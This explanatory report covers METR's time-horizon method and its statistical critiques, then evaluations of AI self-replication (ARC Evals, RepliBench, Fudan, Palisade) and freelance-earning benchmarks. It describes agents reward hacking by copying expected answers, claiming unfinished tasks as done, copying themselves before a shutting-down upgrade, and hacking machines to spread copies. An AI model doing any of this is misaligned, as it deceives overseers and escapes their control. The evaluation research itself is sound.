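METR sets out the calculation in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry. The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β (beta) is the slope. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, whatever the slope. A larger β makes the success rate fall more steeply as tasks get longer. Each AI model has its own h and β.

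The odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal (h/t)^β, so doubling a task's length divides the odds by 2^β. To find the horizon at any success rate p, set P equal to p and solve for t:

t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% it equals 1/4, so the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

METR's program finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Tasks in the same family resemble each other, so the program weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

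To compute the confidence interval, the program draws a new sample of task families at random, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to each new sample, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the interval. A wide interval means the horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

### A worked example

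On its original suite, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* also gives METR's 80% horizon for the model, 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the slope:

27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes, and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + (480/289)^0.58), or about 43%. The same curve gives the other rates in this table.

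| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

Opus 4.5's odds of success fall by about a third with each doubling of task length, so its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes is not a sharp cutoff. A model with the same 50% horizon and a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 72 minutes, compared with 27 for Opus 4.5, but it would succeed on only 38% of eight-hour tasks, slightly less often than Opus 4.5.

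The formula also gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but there is no good reason to believe this figure. According to METR's note on the limits of its method, measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

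### What a 50% horizon means

A horizon of 289 minutes measures how difficult the agent's tasks can be, not how long it runs. An agent could run for a week on repetitive work without having a long horizon. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or copies of an AI could divide them up.

An agent's 50% success rate at its time horizon is an average across tasks, many of which it always completes or always fails. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its horizon at the time. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI models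 and 228 tasks. In 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, every attempt had the same outcome. If attempts were independent and succeeded at the rates the standard curve predicts, the figure would be about 60%.

The risk from an autonomous agent with a 50% success rate depends partly on how its failures are spread across tasks, because an agent acting alone might try again after failing. Suppose it gets three tries at each task and can recognise a success. If every try has an independent 50% chance, it would succeed on 87.5% of tasks. If it always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third, and has a 50% chance per try on the rest, three tries raise its success rate only to 62.5%. An agent that can't get past one step of a task may fail however often it starts over.

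### From the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, when the longest horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR replaced the original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human time of 53 others. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or tasks that an agent could easily cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and most of those 31 have only estimated times.

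METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite. The table gives some of their 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
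| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The extra long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 considerably. They also helped make progress look faster. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times GPT-4's on the original suite and 91 times GPT-4's on the new one. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. The estimate for the period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models released before 2023.

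METR considers the new suite an improvement, but thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR also switched to different testing software, which had a smaller effect. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new.

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting program. The program had been subtracting a penalty that grew with β, so it favored shallow curves. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. The values in the table and the slope in the worked example predate the correction.

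### When models outrun the longest tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's corrected estimate of its time horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this prediction was much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

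The upper end of the interval is so high because Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that to bracket a model's ability, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. When a model fails only a few long tasks, some of the random samples used to compute the interval leave out most of those tasks. The curve fitted to such a sample hardly falls, and it crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. If a model succeeded at everything, the data would set no upper limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact, and quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

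In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to claims that Mythos had "broken" the graph and pointed out that the problem arises only at a 50% success rate. Marcus argues that Mythos is still well below the suite's limit at 80% or 95%, and that 50% is a low bar for a system people have to rely on.

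Marcus is right that the 80% horizon is still within the suite's range. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at about four hours for Mythos. But METR warns in its note on the method's limits that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because the same two numbers, h and β, determine the whole curve. If a model gets better at long tasks only, the fitted curve can become shallower, which lowers its 80% horizon. Poor data on long tasks therefore affects both the 50% and 80% horizons. How much reliability matters depends on the danger. An agent that can attack thousands of machines may need to succeed only occasionally, but one that has to keep a server running for a year can't do so if it fails on half its tasks.

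One solution is to add longer tasks, as METR did in its update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Longer tasks can raise the upper limit that Opus 4.6 had nearly reached, but timing people on them is expensive. Where METR estimates human times instead, errors affect the part of the curve that matters most for the strongest models.

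Another approach compares people and AI by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human workers achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is the better value. METR tried this on a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 to make the training 1% faster, and found expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six AI models.

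The score is the size of an improvement, so an agent can't reach a maximum score by passing every task. The method still needs a human baseline. METR based its figure on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates, and it calls the result very uncertain.

### When an agent cheats

Strong agents also create a scoring problem called reward hacking, where an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. For example, it might find the expected answers in a file and copy them. METR searches for reward hacking with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores.

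These decisions can greatly change a horizon. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 40, and cheats in the other 20. With the slope of 0.58 from the worked example, the formula gives three very different horizons.

| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Success rate at eight hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% | about 16 hours |
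| Leave them out | 50% | 8 hours |
| Count them as failures | 40% | about 4 hours |

Counting cheating as success credits the agent with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure can understate the agent's ability, because it might have done the task properly without the shortcut. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids both errors only if the agent cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do honestly. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look too capable. Researchers can't choose between these results by statistics alone. They need evidence about what the agent would have done otherwise, such as results from the same tasks with the shortcut removed.

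### How much depends on the curve?

Barry tested how much other reasonable choices would change METR's results. He focused on Opus 4.6 because its horizon was nearest to the end of the suite. In one test, he counted all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This can only improve its record, yet its 50% horizon from the standard curve fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because the standard curve puts the failure rate on very easy tasks close to zero. Models occasionally fail such tasks, and the program can fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower. Once Barry removed the failures, the program fitted a steeper curve, which crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

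Errors in the human times bias the result in the same direction. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest therefore probably include many whose lengths METR has overestimated. If a task recorded at 24 hours really takes eight, a model that completes it gets too much credit.

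As a rough check, Barry capped every task at eight hours, which reduced recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. He also added more random error to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to times without error. This suggested removing the errors might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but he couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

Barry considers the choice of tasks more important than any of this. When he used only METR's private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few public research engineering tasks on which the model did very well, and which added almost five hours to its horizon. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, which would mean the model was simply good at that kind of work.

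### Do equal steps in human time mean equal steps in difficulty?

On METR's chart, an increase from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. The standard curve assumes that they also represent the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the Time Horizon 1.1 data. They kept a common slope for all models but replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f, which can rise at different rates but can never fall:

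log-odds of success = a − β × f(log₂ t)

The number a is the AI model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that f rises almost in a straight line over most of the range but is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two minutes.

Where f is flat, a slight gain in ability can produce a large jump in the time horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 49% of tasks at every length between 2 and 30 minutes, so its 50% horizon is below 2 minutes. A slightly better model that succeeds on 51% of the same tasks has a horizon above 30 minutes. Its horizon is more than fifteen times as long, although it completes only two more of these tasks in every hundred.

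The flexible function could have fitted chance patterns in the data, so Nguyen and Fithian checked it on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, predicted the results in each group from the other four, and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Their curve beat the standard curve on all 12, as did a more elaborate version that also lets tasks that take humans the same time differ in difficulty. For most individual AI models, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes from the models taken together.

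The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide. Some of the growth in the middle of METR's chart therefore reflects less improvement than it appears to, but the finding gives no reason to lower the recent horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability number a without converting it to human time. After rescaling, it followed METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how AI ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate. But anyone who wants to know how long a task an agent can complete needs those labels to be right.

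The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that f stays straight beyond that. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AI than day-long ones, horizons could jump within one generation of models. If they are much harder, horizons could stall even as ability keeps improving.

### People have a time horizon too

Opus 4.5's time horizon was more than three times the 1.5 hours METR calculated for its human baseliners, but this hardly shows that it could do more than a professional engineer.

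One problem is that METR treats failures by people and by agents differently. Suppose four professionals attempt a task and only one succeeds, taking eight hours. METR drops the three failures and records the task as eight hours long. An agent that succeeds in half its attempts at tasks like this would then have a 50% time horizon of about eight hours, even though it succeeds twice as often as the people did.

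Researchers could avoid this by finding the task length at which an agent and people succeed equally often. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defends a similar human-relative horizon. It argues that METR's trends at a fixed success rate probably understate how fast AI is approaching human performance, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer.

However, the result depends heavily on the human curve. With a 1.5-hour horizon for people and the Opus 4.5 curve from the worked example, a human slope of 0.3 would make the curves cross at about 16.5 hours, and people would do better on anything longer. If the human slope were 0.5, the curves would cross only after thousands of hours. As the two slopes approach each other, the crossing point increases without limit, which is how such a method can produce horizons of billions of minutes.

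According to the post, the horizons are very sensitive to the human baselines, but a stronger baseline moves the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026. Such a date would still depend on why people failed, because an agent that matches contractors who gave up to start a better-paid task has not matched what those contractors could do.

### What METR defends

METR's note on the limits of time horizons accepts much of this criticism. Its author says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and sees little point in asking whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another. He also stresses that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an agent must use a computer by looking at the screen. An agent that opens accounts through ordinary web pages might therefore be much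 less capable than its software horizon suggests. Naam goes further, arguing that the horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

The author still defends the long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every six to seven months. Errors in individual horizons affect this trend surprisingly little. If every horizon were twice its true length, the doubling time would be unchanged, and AI would reach any given horizon one doubling later than the chart shows. Even errors that grow with task length have little effect on the trend since 2019, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000.

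Estimates of recent trends are less reliable. The note cites a concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that the human times for most long tasks are only estimates. If horizons doubled three times in a year but METR had overestimated the times for the longest tasks by a factor of two, the chart could show four doublings, and the doubling time would appear to be three months instead of four. Over six years, one extra doubling would barely change the estimated doubling time.

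The choice of trend then has a large effect on forecasts. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a model would need about five more doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. This would happen in mid-2028 at one doubling every 196 days, or in early 2027 at one every 89 days. Halving the starting horizon would delay either date by only one doubling.

The existing data are not enough to determine which future to expect. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth models to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR's note gives the example of a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, in which the date when AI can fully take over coding moves between 2028 and 2050 depending on a single assumption about whether each doubling is easier than the last.

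## How is the ability to self-replicate tested?

A time horizon describes how well an agent does computer work in general, but not whether it could do the specific tasks needed to copy itself, such as passing an identity check or keeping a rented server running. Researchers test these abilities separately. They usually report how often agents succeed, but don't time people on the same tasks.

### The 2023 tests by ARC Evals

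Kinniment and colleagues worked at ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR. They tested whether agents could replicate and adapt to new obstacles, a combination they call "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). They objected that most benchmarks used short, self-contained problems, such as multiple-choice questions and programming contests, while the risk depends on what AI systems do in real settings. They therefore gave agents open-ended tasks on real websites and servers.

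The team designed its twelve tasks to be easier than ARA. It was fairly confident that an agent capable of ARA in messy real conditions could solve most or all of them. An agent that fails many of them is therefore probably incapable of ARA, but passing them all would not prove that an agent is capable of it. The four agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the team concluded that the agents were far from capable of ARA.

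In the recorded runs, the agents could write plausible plans and carry out many of the steps, but they couldn't recover when something unexpected happened. One task was to obtain a consenting student's university password with a deceptive email. An agent based on GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions, but it researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the login page, and got stuck signing up for web hosting. In another run, an agent based on Claude had to make sure its scaffolding would restart after a failure. It guessed wrongly where the program was, then issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the program had been real instead of a stand-in.

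Kinniment and colleagues warned that these failures gave little assurance about the next generation of models. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an early version, although OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful and harmless rather than to replicate. The team judged every run against written criteria and did not report how long the tasks took humans, so its results are absolute success rates.

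### Dividing replication into four abilities

Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, built a larger set of tests for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace how a system could fail. Starting from a successful replication, they asked what an agent would need to achieve it, and kept dividing each requirement until the parts were small enough to test. This gave four main abilities and 20 families of tasks, with 86 individual tasks. (AISI's web pages also give 65 tasks in one place and "201" families in another, where a footnote mark seems to have run into the number 20.)

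The table combines the abstract by Black and colleagues with details from the AI Security Institute's blog post about the benchmark, *RepliBench*. The results date from the first half of 2025.

| Ability | Example task | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud computing provider | Good at using providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, but no success on the identity check |
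| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights from a protected server to another one | Some success against simple security, little against more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up a copy on another machine that can then repeat the task | Able to write programs that spread themselves, but weak at setting up working agents |
| Persisting | Build a system for controlling a network of machines, following a fixed specification | Weak at setting up copies that keep running reliably |

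The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a "pass@10" score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when Black and colleagues used only the hardest version of each. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model needs only a 6.7% chance of success per attempt to reach 50%, because 1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. The measure suits an agent that can keep trying without anyone noticing, but it overstates how likely an agent is to succeed if it gets only one chance.

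AISI claims that a model that can't do all of these tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all could replicate. Even the first claim depends on whether an agent could replicate without doing some of the tasks. An agent has no need to steal weights that anyone can download, and one that breaks into other people's servers may never face an identity check.

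Some failures may also have had little to do with ability. AI Security Institute staff saw models claim to have finished tasks without taking any action, refuse after noticing that they were in a simulation, or skip steps that seemed unethical. Kinniment and colleagues had overwritten refusals. Testers who instead leave such behavior in the results can underestimate what a model could do after someone removed its safety training.

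### From under 5% to over 60% in two years

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has run 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations on models released over several years. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's review of AI trends.

Because the tasks stayed the same, this is good evidence that models improved a great deal at this kind of work, but much weaker evidence of how close they were to replicating. The tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and the leading models still did best at the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) and worst at the later ones (installing copies and keeping access to the machines). AISI considered these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete all the stages in order, undetected. It also had no evidence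 that models try to replicate spontaneously.

### Why component success rates can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying an agent's separate success rates for the four abilities gives its chance of a complete replication only if it gets one try at each stage, each stage starts in the same condition as its test, and success at one stage makes success at the next neither more nor less likely. Under these assumptions, an agent that succeeds in 60% of the tests of each ability has a 0.6⁴, or about 13%, chance of a complete replication. The table shows how the result for the same agent changes under other assumptions.

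| What happens in the full run | Chance of replicating |
|---|---|
| The stages are independent, with one try at each | 13% |
| The agent passes all four stages in the same 60% of settings and fails them all in the rest | 60% |
| Every setting has at least one stage that the agent can't pass | 0% |
| The stages are independent, and the agent gets three tries at each | 77% |
| As above, but each failed try has a 50% chance of alerting someone who ends the run | 31% |
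| One try at each stage, and one success in five leaves a mistake that blocks the next stage | 7% |

The zero is possible because the agent fails each stage in 40% of settings, and the settings where it fails can differ from stage to stage. For instance, one company might have strict identity checks but poor network security, while another has the opposite. The last row matters because testers usually start each component test from a clean setup, whereas in a real attempt the agent would have to work with whatever it left behind at the previous stage.

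Multiplying pass@10 scores is even worse. Four components with scores of 50% each would give an estimate of about 6% for the whole sequence, but if all attempts are independent, an agent that gets one try at each component would complete the sequence about once in 50,000 runs.

Researchers have to test the stages together to find out which of these assumptions is most accurate. AI Security Institute researchers list such end-to-end tests in realistic security conditions as future work, and say the tests are hard to build because real systems are complex.

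### Milestones and expert help

A score of 0% on an end-to-end test doesn't show whether the agent nearly finished or never got started. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) split tasks into milestones and estimated how much help an agent would need from an expert to complete them.

One way to measure the expert's help is to count the bits of information in the choices they make for the agent. If an agent gets stuck once and the expert picks the right one of eight next steps it has proposed, that help amounts to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If another agent gets stuck five times and the expert has to choose among 16 proposals each time, the help amounts to 5 × 4 = 20 bits. Both agents could easily score 0% in a handful of unaided runs. But if they picked among their own proposals at random, the first would succeed about once in 8 runs, and the second about once in a million.

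This measure can therefore show progress long before an agent completes the whole task. It also suits agents that need only occasional help. Black and colleagues say that replication could soon become possible with human assistance, even if models don't improve in their weak areas.

The expert helps the model rather than serving as a human baseline. Someone has to work out afresh how much help each new model needs, which makes the method laborious to repeat. Experts also differ in how much their hints reveal. A hint that explains the whole remaining plan may look like one small intervention even though it provides most of the solution.

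### The Fudan claims

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that two AI systems fully replicated themselves in tests at Fudan University in Shanghai. One system used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and the other used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, both openly available models. The team told each system to replicate itself on the local device and then did not intervene. A trial counted as a success if it ended with a separate, running copy that had the same functions as the original.

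The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five of ten. Ten trials give only a rough success rate, with 95% confidence intervals of about 55% to 100% for Qwen and 19% to 81% for Llama. Neither system ever refused. In some failed trials, the Llama system didn't account for the need to give a working copy its own running language model. In another, a system shut down its own model while trying to fix a conflict.

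A follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested whether 32 AI systems could copy themselves into a separate container, an isolated environment that works much like another computer. Each system had to request the container using credentials from its instructions, transfer its files, install missing software, and start both the model and the scaffolding. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded in 70% of trials, and one with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

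At least one success in ten attempts is a lenient threshold, since a system with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of meeting it. But success rates generally rose with the models' scores on a public benchmark of general ability, which is hard to explain by luck.

These results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models and reported minimal risk. Pan and colleagues argue that the companies failed to bring out their models' full abilities. The Fudan scaffolding made models plan three steps ahead and spell out what was missing. The team published its design, and says the companies had not described theirs in enough detail for others to repeat their tests. It also points out that METR, OpenAI and DeepMind had agents install a different, smaller model, while a Fudan system had to copy itself, so that the copy could make further copies.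 In the 2024 study, both systems did this when told to.

Both arguments have some merit, but the Fudan task leaves out most of what makes replication difficult in the real world. The agents already had their own weights in a local folder, the researchers provided the hardware and permission to use it, and nobody tried to stop them. Of the four RepliBench abilities, the studies mainly tested replicating onto compute. They are convincing evidence that fairly small models could copy and restart themselves under these conditions by 2024, but not that the models were capable of ARA as Kinniment and colleagues define it, which also requires earning money and obtaining computing power. Much of the dispute is therefore about which of these abilities the "red line" refers to.

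The studies provide even less evidence about propensity, because the team told the agents to replicate. Pan and colleagues describe one case in which an agent, without being told to replicate, copied itself to another machine before an upgrade that would have shut it down. But its instructions were to try to keep the system operating and preserve its running processes during the upgrade. Copying itself was a drastic way to do that, though hardly a goal the agent had come up with on its own.

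*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) argues that a high success rate at replication isn't the same as a high risk of it. It gives more than 20 agents realistic work and measures how often and how severely they replicate out of control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly has agents manage a cluster of servers under heavy load or with scarce resources, and no instruction mentions replication. This design tests propensity better than Pan and colleagues' main trials do. However, starting more copies of a program is also a normal way to handle heavy load, so the researchers have to decide how many copies are too many.

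### Replication by breaking into other computers

The Fudan systems had permission to use the machines they copied themselves to. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, removed that permission in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their agents had to find and exploit a security flaw in a web application, gain access to the computer running it, and start a working copy of themselves there. The team used four types of flaw.

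| Model | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |

The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead, which may be weaker than they are. Their results measure how well they can break in and set up an AI system. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% therefore doesn't show that it could spread copies of itself. The lower Qwen rates are more direct evidence of self-replication, and Air and colleagues report that a successful copy could attack another target and repeat the process. In one run, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, an agent spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

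A chain like this can grow even when success rates are low. If every copy makes ten attempts with a 19% chance each, it produces 1.9 new copies on average, and the number of copies nearly doubles with each generation. But this assumes that there are always more targets as weak as those in the test. Palisade's public simulator makes the same assumption. Using the results for Opus, it produced 13,000 simulated copies within twelve hours, which the researchers call an upper limit. The Decoder notes that the test computers had weak defences and that the team told agents which machines to attack. Outside the test, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough graphics processors by itself.

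Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who wasn't involved, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". In comments to *The Guardian* reported in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he added that malicious programs have copied themselves between computers for decades, and that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each copy would be very conspicuous. Another expert, Watkins, told Live Science in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the threat was probably less urgent for now than ordinary hacking and ransomware.

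The objection about size becomes weaker as small models improve. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose weights take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, did better than its 122-billion-parameter predecessor. In October 2026, Anthropic said that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes (KSL, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*). The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the reply that the experiments were simplified and that the controlling model ran elsewhere. If the controlling model did run elsewhere, the devices didn't hold everything a self-sufficient copy would need.

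### What a human time would add

Pan and colleagues, Air and colleagues, and AISI all report their replication results as absolute success rates. Such a rate would be enough if a test reproduced real replication completely, but every test so far covers only part of replication or makes it easier. The success rate alone doesn't show how much easier the test is than real replication.

AISI's trends review estimates how long its ordinary software tasks would take a person, but gives no such estimates for its replication tasks. It reports that models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. The times are experts' estimates, but they give an idea of how demanding the work is. On the replication tasks, success rose from under 5% to over 60%, but those tasks could take a professional ten minutes each or two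 days each, and the two cases would imply very different things about how agents might cope with a full replication.

Timing humans on the same task would also help settle the argument about Palisade's targets. If professional security testers needed ten minutes to break into them, O'Reilly's description would be fair, and the 81% would be weak evidence about better-defended networks. If they needed two days, the result would be much more alarming.

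For the Fudan task, the choice of baseliner would matter a lot. Pan and colleagues list five steps for copying the system by hand, but the agents didn't see them. Someone who knew the steps might work for a few minutes and spend the rest of the time waiting for files to transfer. A skilled newcomer would first have to work out how the system fits together, as the agents did, so the newcomer's time would be the fairer comparison. That time would also have to exclude file transfers, which depend on the size of the model and the speed of the connection.

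Human completion time is least useful as a measure of difficulty for persistence. An engineer might keep a copy running for a year with only a few hours of work, spread over dozens of small repairs. The task would count as short on METR's scale, but an agent that failed at one of those repairs could lose the server.

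## How is the ability to earn money and obtain computing power tested?

An agent that copies itself to a rented server will lose the server if it can't pay the bill. RepliBench's resource tasks cover steps such as opening an account with a cloud provider, but they don't show whether an agent can earn more than it spends. Researchers test this by giving agents freelance jobs to do, or simulated businesses or real shops to run, and measuring how much money they make.

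METR's expenditure horizon also uses dollars to compare AI with people, but here dollars determine whether the agent can keep running. Suppose a job pays a fee F, the agent succeeds with probability p, and each attempt uses computing that costs c. Its average profit per attempt is

profit = p × F − c

so it breaks even when p = c/F. With an invented fee of $200 and a computing cost of $20, the agent needs to succeed only 10% of the time. No employer would keep a worker who failed nine jobs out of ten, but that success rate could be enough to keep an agent running.

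### Freelance jobs at market prices

One way to price an agent's work is to give it jobs that clients have already paid people to do. The human baseline is then the price the client paid, so researchers don't need to time anyone. OpenAI did this in SWE-Lancer (2025). According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), the benchmark has over 1,400 real software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, with total payouts of $1 million. The best models at the time failed most of them. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* uses estimated prices for its own 1,100 or so programming tasks, and these are harder to trust. The paper reports an average of about $306 and a total of roughly $1.6 million, but 1,100 tasks at $306 would come to only about $340,000.

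*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers work beyond software. Its 240 projects include architecture, product design, animation and audio editing. Most came from Upwork freelancers, who sold the researchers a finished piece of work with its brief and input files, and reported what it cost and how long it took. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, and the means were $633 and 28.9 hours. The agent gets the same brief and files. Three people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides.

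At the benchmark's release in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The six projects were worth about $290 each, less than half the average for all 240.

By July 2026 the best result was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The center, which developed the index with Scale AI, had also improved elicitation, so some of the gain comes from the new setup. Agents could now use over 30 professional applications and work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised each piece of work before submission. The spending cap also rose to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, from the $30 that Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives for the earlier tests.

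The table compares these caps with what each agent would earn per attempt if the projects it completed paid the average price.

| Model | Projects completed | Average income per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
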